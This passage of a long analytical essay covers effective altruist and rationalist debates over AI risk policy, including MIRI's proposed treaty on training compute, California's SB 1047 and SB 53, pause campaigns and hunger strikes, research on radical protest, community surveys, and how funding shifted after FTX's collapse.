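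This was the opposite of Stephen Clare's advice to ask for reasonable protections and avoid the word "pause". But MIRI did not want to lead a mass movement either. It decided not to invest in protests, which it thought others did better, and put its effort into articles, interviews and a book.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so they want governments to ban its development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives the details of their proposal.

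Under the draft, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² calculations. Developers would need approval from a new international agency for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the agency could monitor the training and order a halt. Anything larger would be illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council approved an exception for something like medical technology. The 10²⁴ ceiling is about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, and less than a third of the estimate for DeepSeek's V3.

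Governments would also have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s do at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so a developer just under the chip limit would need 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout training. The same cluster could pass the reporting threshold in about a week, so governments would have to rely on small developers to report mid-sized runs honestly.

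The drafters describe these numbers as guesses that need more study, and more efficient training methods would soon make them obsolete. The draft therefore restricts research into such methods, and lets the agency's head change the limits immediately for thirty days while the council decides whether to keep the change. This deals with the overhang far better than the 2023 letter did. But it would also let officials decide which ideas computer scientists may pursue, and Matthew Barnett had feared something similar when he warned about an indefinite pause.

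### How effective altruists and rationalists received the book

The book sold well at first. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi reported that it had reached eighth place in Apple's non-fiction chart and second place in Britain. Some readers who already worried about AI criticized it. Transformer's *Book Review* said that it should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reviewer on the EA Forum had hoped for a clear account of how modern AI works and why experts fear it, and was disappointed.

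Scott Alexander reviewed the book more favorably in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recommending it to ordinary readers, though he puts the risk below 25 percent himself. He wrote that most people in AI safety are unsure and want modest measures for now. They want to keep the companies honest, help careful ones stay competitive, and decide what to do next when the danger is clearer. MIRI considers these measures far too weak.

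Alexander accepted that the major powers could enforce a ban once they had all agreed to one, since they have done so with other weapons. But he found that Yudkowsky and Soares offered little plan for reaching that agreement beyond good journalism, conversation, protest and voting. They also stressed that countries should bomb a rogue state's data centres even if that state threatened nuclear war, which he thought would help hostile critics. Still, he was reluctant to dismiss the plan, because he had once doubted that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and years later MIT students told Alexander privately that it had drawn them into AI safety.

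Clara Collier, a rationalist who also worries about superintelligence, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. She objected that the case for the treaty depends on a prediction the book barely defends, that one AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. She argued that if several competing systems improve over years instead, people will get more than one chance to control them, and today's research will be useful. Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, but Collier was not convinced. Another rationalist complained in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Collier had lost track of the larger question, unlike other critics who found faults in the book.

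Collier is right that this prediction matters to the policy. A government that expects gradual progress could reasonably raise the limits as it learns from each generation of models, but one that expects a leap can't know which generation will be the last safe one.

### MacAskill's objections

The most prominent critic in effective altruism was William MacAskill. In a short review he called the proposed ban extremely unlikely, and possibly harmful if the leading companies stopped while others caught up. Rob Bensinger of MIRI called this complacent in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill answered that he found the situation crazy and wanted governments to be able to slow AI down in future. He thought the chance of an AI takeover was high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, and his own estimate was nearer the bottom of that range. He favored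 "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little.

MacAskill worried that the book's message might draw people away from easier improvements, or encourage governments to put all advanced AI in a few hands, which would make it easier for people to seize power. Readers might also decide that a ban would never happen and give up. He knew of a rich donor who took the danger seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor had come to think that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and wouldn't discuss it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's Time essay was largely responsible. This is only one anecdote, and MacAskill said he didn't know whether the book was good or bad for the world overall.

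One reader asked why MacAskill's many measures couldn't include proposing a plan that would work. Another thought his easier wins would leave the risk above 50 percent.

Suppose a given amount of effort can go either into modest measures or into a campaign for a ban. If the modest measures would cut the risk by a quarter and a ban would cut it by nine-tenths, the campaign does more good only if it raises the chance of a ban by more than 0.25/0.9, or about 28 percentage points. If the modest measures would cut the risk by 1 percent, the campaign needs to raise that chance by only 1.1 points. These thresholds are the same whether the initial risk is 10 or 95 percent, because it cancels out. MIRI and MacAskill argued a great deal about how likely doom is, but their choice of strategy depends more on how much modest measures can achieve. The level of risk matters more when deciding whether a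 ban's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, defended MacAskill in a long exchange with Bensinger under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger came to suspect that MacAskill agreed with MIRI on most of what matters for policy, including that AI companies are irresponsible and that governments should monitor computing power. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised a much stronger claim, so critics were entitled to attack that claim.

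One disagreement remained, over the pace of AI progress. MacAskill leaned slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would be good, because society would take AI seriously sooner and a later burst of AI self-improvement would have less spare computing power to use. Few people at MIRI would agree.

### What California's bill taught each side

State senator Scott Wiener had already tried the modest approach in California, where he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had three sponsors, the Californian term for organisations that formally back a bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

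The bill's final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the ceiling in the treaty MIRI later proposed. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

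Wiener made large concessions. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill and said that the federal government should set such rules. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter supporting the bill. Both houses passed it comfortably.

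Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but miss a small one making important decisions. Exactly a year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down.

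Supporters of patient legislative work can cite SB 53 as proof that one defeat isn't final. Campaigners can reply that SB 1047 was already a compromise, that its supporters kept weakening it, and that it failed anyway. MIRI had predicted in May 2024 that most bills meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises", and the path from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits that prediction well. But a bolder bill would not necessarily have done better. Newsom found SB 1047 too strict, and he is unlikely to have signed a stricter bill without much more pressure from voters.

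The bill's opponents learned that they could win and should organise. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that in August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network promised to oppose candidates who did not share its pro-AI agenda.

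### Two camps

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did.

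Tegmark argued on LessWrong that AI safety had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members consider superintelligence inevitable, for reasons such as capitalism or China, and want their own company or country to get there first. Camp B opposes racing. Both camps had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and he had designed the new statement partly to separate them. In his experience, Camp A prefers voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for new medicines, which independent experts must approve before sale.

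Two camps are too few to describe effective altruists, although the statement did separate the company heads from their critics. MacAskill is in neither camp. Anthropic belongs in Camp A by Tegmark's definition, but unlike OpenAI, it cautiously supported binding rules in California. Signatures are also an imperfect guide to opinion. Tegmark mentions an employee of a top company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences. An EA Forum user who reposted his essay concluded that most of the movement, measured by money and influence, was in Camp A, although a poll of 39 Forum users showed more support for some kind of pause than for racing.

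### The case for working inside the companies

Effective altruists who take jobs at AI companies say that careful people should be present there, and Shlegeris made a modest version of that case early in 2025. He imagined a company in a hurry, with managers who care little about catastrophe and perhaps ten employees who worry about it. Those employees could not stop the company, but they could persuade it to adopt easy precautions, such as monitoring what its AI agents do, and outside researchers could prepare precautions for them to use. The argument holds even if the company isn't good, as long as it is willing to accept help that takes little effort on its part.

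Transformer credits safety researchers with winning large amounts of computing power for alignment research and with criticising companies that neglect safeguards. OpenAI's record is less encouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working to align superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

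Leike's resignation supports both sides. It shows that a company can use a safety team for good publicity and then deny it resources, which critics call "safetywashing". But the public learned about the problem because Leike had worked at the company. Speaking out was possible but very expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, was ready to give up a large part of his family's wealth to be free to criticise the company. By the end of 2025 there was decent evidence that safety staff could get research done and warn the public, but much less that they could make a company slow down.

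### Elmore leaves effective altruism

Holly Elmore had organised effective altruists for a decade, first at Harvard, and had worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement. She left her job to campaign for a pause in AI development and now runs PauseAI's American branch. Late in 2025 she wrote on the EA Forum that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist.

Her main charge was that effective altruists had made staying on good terms with AI companies part of what "AI safety" meant. She argued that their training was technical, that the companies offered status and money, and that people who went to change the industry from within soon found reasons to defend it. She said effective altruists refused to come to her protests, then cited the small turnout as proof that protests don't work. She also accused Open Philanthropy of refusing to fund pause campaigns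 in 2023 because it served Anthropic's interests.

The complaint about turnout is a good one, because boycotting a tactic doesn't show whether it works. The accusation against Open Philanthropy needs more evidence than she gave. Its leaders had close personal and financial ties to Anthropic, but they had doubted the value of campaigns against AI since 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

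Several people who replied thought the disagreement was more ordinary. One wrote that reasonable people differ about how the public will react to a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside companies and how likely doom is. The same person asked what PauseAI's efforts had cost and achieved. Elmore answered that such critics treat a pause as all or nothing, when a campaign that falls short of a pause can still make smaller safety measures look moderate. Others, including some who liked PauseAI, told her that insulting a whole community was a poor way to win it over. She did not want its approval, and PauseAI accepts anyone who wants a pause for any reason, such as artists who feel robbed.

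### The turn towards advanced AI in 2025

While Elmore was leaving, the movement's main institutions were focusing more on AI. In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, though its older advice on other problems stayed online. Its job board still advertised safety roles at OpenAI and Anthropic, which disgusted some of Elmore's supporters.

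MacAskill had also changed his mind, telling 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In 2012 and 2013, he had found seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* frustrating because he expected the work to have little effect. He now admits he was wrong about that.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, written later that year, he wanted EA to take on the questions that AI safety leaves out, such as whether AI systems have welfare, how people might use them to stage a coup, and how they could distort public debate. He rejected the common views that EA would fade as AI safety became a separate field and that it should go back to global health and animals. He suggested that about 15 percent of members should work on neglected areas like these for now, rising to 30 percent or more. He thought these areas needed people more than alignment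 did, because a safety researcher could already start on around $1 million a year, including shares, while a public campaigner earns much less and "gets a lot more hate".

He also told effective altruists to stop worrying about their image. The left disliked their billionaires, the right had turned against them over SB 1047, and the technology industry had done so over Altman's dismissal. If they were going to be controversial anyway, they might as well say what they believed. MIRI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

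MacAskill expected the movement to receive billions of dollars in new donations as AI companies rose in value, because hundreds of people who owned shares in them would have a great deal to give. That money could pay for a lot of good work, but it would also make more of the movement dependent on the success of the companies it was supposed to judge. Elmore had already complained about this dependence.

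### Whether to build a mass movement

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, argued for a mass movement in a 2025 report. It found that most advocacy on AI had been slow and expert-driven and did not draw on public energy. AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and the researchers thought a movement could put pressure on companies and governments that experts alone could not. Transformer lists several successes of insider advocacy, including the British government's AI Security Institute, which hired leading researchers from the companies to test their models. But the European Union was already preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Leading the Future had also started with over 200 times the yearly budget of Elmore's group, about $440,000, so its opponents could hardly hope to outspend it.

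Supporters often cite the environmental movement. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that it succeeded because its groups use different tactics, with some changing public opinion while others elect candidates or buy shares in energy companies to put pressure on them. These tactics can work together because the groups share the goal of limiting warming. People angry about AI have no shared goal. Striking screenwriters want protection for their jobs, residents near a planned data centre want it built somewhere else, and neither demand would prevent a superintelligence. Rogers thought regular meetings might produce a common aim but wasn't sure.

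Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a broad coalition would make things worse because simple slogans would come to dominate it and it would end up promoting unworkable or mistaken proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, shared this fear and cited data centres' water use, an issue on which many opponents of AI and many safety researchers disagree even about the facts. Leicht also warned that moderate organisations would suffer by association with protesters whom the public regards as cranks.

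Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, answered the first objection by saying that his group welcomes people with any motive but asks them to accept its own proposals, so a new member who hates data centres still ends up campaigning for a pause. This works as long as the organisers stay in charge, which gets harder as a movement grows. He was more worried about partisanship, because he had seen climate change become a party issue in America. The danger is real, but staying small offers little protection against it, since SB 1047 drew a backlash from the right without a mass movement behind it.

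### Civil disobedience and hunger strikes

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate and abortion-rights protests, wanted to go further, as Morgan (2026) recounts in UnHerd. In 2024 he and another activist he had met through PauseAI started Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence. Elmore says she had thrown the founders out because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI's members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained doors shut, and several faced trial. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage during a public event and served Altman with a subpoena to appear at their trial.

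By then Reichstadter had left Stop AI after internal disputes. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing general AI. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, followed a few days later outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked for less, wanting DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. Katja Grace's game suggests why this promise is easier to make, since a company that fears a race loses nothing by agreeing to stop when everybody else does. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. The strikes got a fair amount of press coverage, but neither company responded.

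Leicht's warning about association soon looked less theoretical. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. That autumn, Stop AI's new leader was moving the group away from slogans about everybody dying because he thought very frightened people shut down.

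### What experiments show about radical protest

Social scientists have tested whether radicals discredit moderates, mostly using causes other than AI. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters blocked roads or damaged property than when they protested more mildly.

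A movement may do better with both a moderate and a radical wing. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. This is some evidence against Elmore's claim that asking for a pause makes smaller measures look moderate, though the researchers measured support for groups and she was talking about policies.

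Rogers and three colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted the motorway around London for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This doesn't prove that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil caused the increase in support, because someone who began following climate news that week might have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth anyway.

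Together these studies suggest that radical tactics make the groups that use them less popular but may help moderate groups in the same movement. None of the studies involved AI, and apparently nobody has repeated them with AI groups. One reason the result might not apply to AI is that moderates can benefit from the contrast only if the public can tell the groups apart, and most people have heard of neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. Even on the EA Forum, one user blamed PauseAI after protesters interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer. The user then had to apologise because the protesters were from Stop AI.

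## What members say in surveys and what funders pay for

Holly Elmore accused effective altruists of siding with the AI companies, and Max Tegmark sorted everyone in AI safety into two camps, but neither relied on a survey of the people they described. The largest such survey is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities now runs. Members have rated causes in it since 2015.

Global health and poverty clearly led that year. Support for most other causes then grew until 2020, partly because members changed their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 percent of members had switched causes since joining. Of these, 57 percent (nearly a quarter of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

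The causes' ratings diverged after 2020. By 2024 climate change and mental health had fallen to their lowest ratings so far, while AI and animal welfare had kept rising. In the 2024 edition, the latest with published results, about 1,850 people rated the causes on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI tied with global health, and about 70 percent of respondents gave each of them one of the two highest ratings. AI was a top priority for 35 percent and global health for 30 percent. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause on the list, including mental health, which came last.

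### The more and the less engaged

Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. The answers depended heavily on how involved people said they were:

| Share of resources for | Highly engaged | Less engaged | All respondents | If a quarter were highly engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophes | 38.9% | 29.7% | about 35% | 32% |
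| Present-day human causes | 29.6% | 45.8% | about 37% | 42% |

The last column shows what the averages would be if only a quarter of effective altruists were highly engaged and the rest thought like the less engaged respondents. The near-tie would become a ten-point lead for helping people alive today. The overall averages imply that somewhat more than half of the respondents were highly engaged, but people who rarely read the EA Forum are less likely to see the survey or complete it.

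*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone involved with the community, "however loosely", to take part. But about 40 percent fewer people answered than in 2022, so some of the change in results between the two surveys may come from people who stopped answering.

Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, sex or student status. One explanation is that people who study the arguments longer come to fear AI more. Another is that most of the new jobs are in AI, so people who fear it stay and others leave. The second probably explains part of the pattern. When Rethink Priorities asked dissatisfied members for their reasons, 16 percent complained about too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Surveying people only once can't show how large each effect is.

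Longtermism did not become more popular as AI became a higher priority. On average, respondents were neutral about the claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most, with one group agreeing and another disagreeing, and agreement fell very slightly after 2022. Longtermism and fear of AI usually went together in the survey, although a person can fear AI without being a longtermist. Respondents who rated AI highly gave longtermist causes almost twice as much as those who rated it low, and they were more likely to agree with the claim about the long-term future. They were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts.

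### A survey with a different answer

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, got a different result when it surveyed about 250 effective altruists in early 2024. They rated global health, animal welfare and work on effective giving as the most promising causes, ahead of AI. They had expected other members to put AI first. On a five-point scale, they predicted an average rating of 4.43 for AI, but the actual average was 3.84. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while respondents had expected more than 40 percent to agree.

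A researcher at Rethink Priorities disputed this on the EA Forum. He pointed out that AI and biosecurity came first in the EA Survey's larger samples of more than 500 employees of EA organisations and 800 people doing direct work. He also thought "promising" was a poor measure of priority, because people can call every cause promising and the word may suit a young cause better than an established one. AE Studio's questionnaire was also meant for effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment, since those who did had a separate survey. Leaving out people who had chosen AI as their career was bound to make AI look less popular.

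The EA Survey is therefore the better guide to members' priorities. AE Studio's more useful finding is that respondents overestimated one another's enthusiasm for AI. Members who wrongly believe that everyone else has stopped prioritizing malaria may not mention that they still do, which leads more people to make the same mistake.

### What members think of a pause

Ratings of causes reveal little about strategy. MacAskill takes AI very seriously and still thought that campaigning for a ban might do harm.

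In AE Studio's other survey, of roughly 125 alignment researchers, more than 60 percent agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Because the statement covers both pausing and slowing, someone who wants strict licensing but no halt could agree with it. The respondents came from more than twenty organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and 18 percent helped to lead one. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, so their support did not depend on believing that it was almost here. AE Studio's analysis found that how much people valued liberty predicted their answers better than any other trait it measured.

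In August 2025 somebody who had heard effective altruists accused both of racing ahead and of wanting to stop AI for ever put the question to the EA Forum. Readers placed themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building general AI. The 39 votes fell as follows:

| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build artificial general intelligence | 13% |
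| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Speed up AI at a safer American company | 5% |

A parallel poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, drew about 30 people, who could endorse as many positions as they liked. A global pause starting now was the most popular. Voters also liked making progress very slow, and pausing after a disaster or once AI greatly sped up its own development. A pause by one country alone had almost no support. Katja Grace's game would lead one to expect this gap between a global and a unilateral pause. Most voters strongly opposed never building general AI, which suggests that they want it later and safer.

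Both polls also asked about personal conduct. Roughly 70 percent of the 27 people who answered on the EA Forum thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept a job making the models more capable. LessWrong voters approved of safety jobs even at the less careful companies, and thought it was fine to pay for AI but not to invest in it. These answers give Elmore's complaint some support, because respondents often favoured a pause while tolerating work for the companies it would restrain. The two views are compatible, since people can permit conduct they wouldn't recommend.

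The poll is weak evidence about either community as a whole. Even if the 39 voters had been a random sample, the true share who wanted a pause now could have been anywhere from about 15 to 41 percent. They weren't a random sample, because people with strong views on a pause are more likely to click on a poll about one. The scale was also a problem, because a reader who wanted a global pause but opposed a unilateral one had to choose a point between the two.

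### Larger surveys of rationalists

A bigger sample reduces random error but not the bias from who chooses to answer. It can still show how unusual the most vocal people are. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander describes the answers of 5,975 readers. His comment section had seemed full of people demanding harsher punishments, but 86 percent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Arguments under a forum post could be similarly misleading about opinion on a pause. Alexander's write-up covers crime, architecture and Long COVID, among other subjects, but not the risk from AI.

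LessWrong's census is smaller and drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. In 2023 the median respondent gave humanity a 65 percent chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90 percent of people. The remaining 35 percent covers catastrophes from any cause, including war and disease. Respondents were moderately pleased that LessWrong had come to publish so much about AI alignment, rating the effect on the world 6.7 out of 10. Only 28 percent considered themselves effective altruists, and another 35 percent "sorta" did.

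The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* stayed open into January 2026. One reader was surprised that it didn't ask how people use language models or what they think of them. The organiser replied that he had asked about this the year before but cut the questions because the census was too long.

### Leaders and their guest list

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people it had invited to its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine let it publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Half expected that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

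The estimates are close to older ones. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, from a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in 2021, gives two median estimates of the chance that AI will ruin most of the future's value: 20 percent because of too little technical safety research, and 30 percent because of systems not doing what their owners intended. Only 44 of about 117 people replied, and the wording differs too much for a careful comparison. But insiders apparently did not become much more or less frightened over the next five years, when ChatGPT and its successors came out.

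The leaders could each choose up to three of fourteen areas that should get significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15 percent. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI from seizing power by itself, mostly because of those who expected general AI after 2032.

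The question was about additional resources, so the leaders may still have valued technical work but thought it already had enough. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one area meant less for another, while others may have voted to expand everything. "Advocacy" could mean either talking to legislators or marching through London. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, with much more money for it.

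An EA Forum user objected to presenting the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. He argued that the organisers had invited people from one circle, told them to read memos in which its best-known members called for more attention to human takeovers, and then polled them on the subject. He estimated that this circle accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that there was an effect but thought it was smaller, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos came first and many people had probably answered before reading any.

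A second critic named groups with different outlooks, such as MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning and Anthropic. He worried less about who was admitted than about averaging the views of a few original thinkers with those of many other guests. These objections matter most for the advice about resources. A reading list probably didn't raise many people's risk estimates from 5 percent to 25 percent, but it could easily have made them think of human takeovers first. A simpler problem with the 25 percent estimate is that people who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in the field.

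### How FTX's collapse changed the money

For most of 2022 the movement seemed to have more money than it could spend. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Charities lost grants they had expected, and some had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to give back about $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for a few months, then set a higher standard for them. FTX's administrators sold its shares in Anthropic, which had cost $500 million, for about $1.3 billion. The proceeds went to creditors.

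Bankman-Fried had also damaged the reputation of politics among effective altruists. In the spring of 2022 a political fund he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon, who lost the primary by a wide margin. After FTX went bankrupt, many of the movement's leading figures said little in public, partly on legal advice. ChatGPT came out nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, so the public began to take an interest in AI just when the movement was least inclined to speak. When AE Studio asked members whether the affair reflected deeper problems with EA, their answers were spread almost evenly around the middle of the scale.

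The collapse left work on AI risk heavily dependent on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. A cautious decision by the couple could now affect the whole field. In 2024, out of caution, Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community, right-leaning think tanks and work on whether digital minds can suffer. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that controversial grants took up his time and energy as well as his money.

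### Grants by cause

Grant totals don't support AE Studio's claim that funding matched members' predictions better than their actual views. AE Studio suggested that its respondents had overestimated support for AI because they were thinking of where the money went. Stephen McAleese counted Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 and found that about $336 million of the $2.8 billion, or 12 percent, had gone to AI safety. Global health received far more. Open Philanthropy had also promised $300 million to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2023 to 2025. GiveWell, which has many other donors, directed about $400 million to health programmes in 2024.

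On these figures, AI gets a smaller share of the money than members would give it. They wanted about 35 percent to go to longtermist causes, though these also include pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the difference arises because the total goes back to GiveWell's early partnership with Moskovitz, and so includes years when hardly anyone applied for AI grants. In 2024, Open Philanthropy planned to double its spending on global catastrophic risks within a few years. Another reason for the difference is that bednets can absorb more money than alignment research can. The leaders at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than funds.

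Grant totals also leave out some of the movement's resources. 80,000 Hours directs its readers towards AI, and these totals don't include its website, its advisers or the careers of people who follow its advice. A member who complains that AI has taken over EA may be thinking of conferences and job boards, and could be right about those.

### Research, policy and campaigns

Most of the identifiable money for AI risk goes to technical research and work with AI companies and governments rather than public campaigning. Grant databases usually sort grants by cause, not tactic, so an exact division would require reading each grant. An EA Forum analysis did this for technical safety in October 2024 and found that Open Philanthropy had granted $28 million that year, 68 percent of it for testing what models can do. Excluding those tests, technical funding had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022.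 In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for another $40 million of technical research over five months, and said it could spend much more if the applications were good.

Policy work gets large grants too. Open Philanthropy started Helen Toner's think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with $55 million over five years, and has also funded fellows who work on technology in Congress and federal agencies. The $40 million for the 2025 research programme is about 90 times the yearly budget of Elmore's PauseAI US.

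Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, set out its priorities in October 2025, shortly before it became Coefficient Giving. The funder wanted to help people see what AI systems can do, develop technical and political safeguards, and train more people for the field. Its priorities did not include a mass campaign for a pause. It has supported AI journalism and 80,000 Hours, whose videos explain the danger to millions of viewers, but it mostly leaves it to others to tell the public what to demand.

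American law explains only a small part of this. As Todd noted, foundations can't contribute to election campaigns. They also can't earmark grants for lobbying, but they can pay for public education and lawful demonstrations. So Coefficient Giving is reluctant mainly because of its views on what works and which controversies are worth having. Holden Karnofsky's fear in 2016 of antagonising AI researchers fits this explanation, as does Moskovitz's later dislike of controversy. Elmore also suspects a financial motive. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has since moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle.

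Campaigners have had to find money elsewhere. PauseAI and its American branch rely largely on individual donations, and in 2023 Elmore sought money for her first campaign on Manifund, a site where donors choose which projects to fund. MIRI has a wealthier backer in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money. When MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, the fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute can pay for its own campaigns because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $665 million in 2021.

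Tallinn therefore helped to finance both Anthropic and an organisation that wants companies like it to stop. Peter Thiel had earlier been in a similar position. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount that he was MIRI's main donor when Yudkowsky introduced him to DeepMind's founders, and that he became DeepMind's first investor. They describe the field as an elite-led project, closer to the nuclear safety community than to the climate or animal movements, whose founders presented their causes early on as social problems. Because the field grew through a few wealthy donors, it had little need to raise money from the public and so got little practice at persuading people.

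### Where the answers and the grants part

Members and funders both divide their support mainly between global health and catastrophic risks, and both still support work on poverty. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an EA Forum user claimed that most of the movement's money was in Tegmark's Camp A, but gave no figures. The grant records fit this claim poorly, because most AI grants pay for research, testing and policy advice, which a supporter of racing and a supporter of a pause could both want. The claim is more plausible for investments, since shares in Anthropic help to fund the race.

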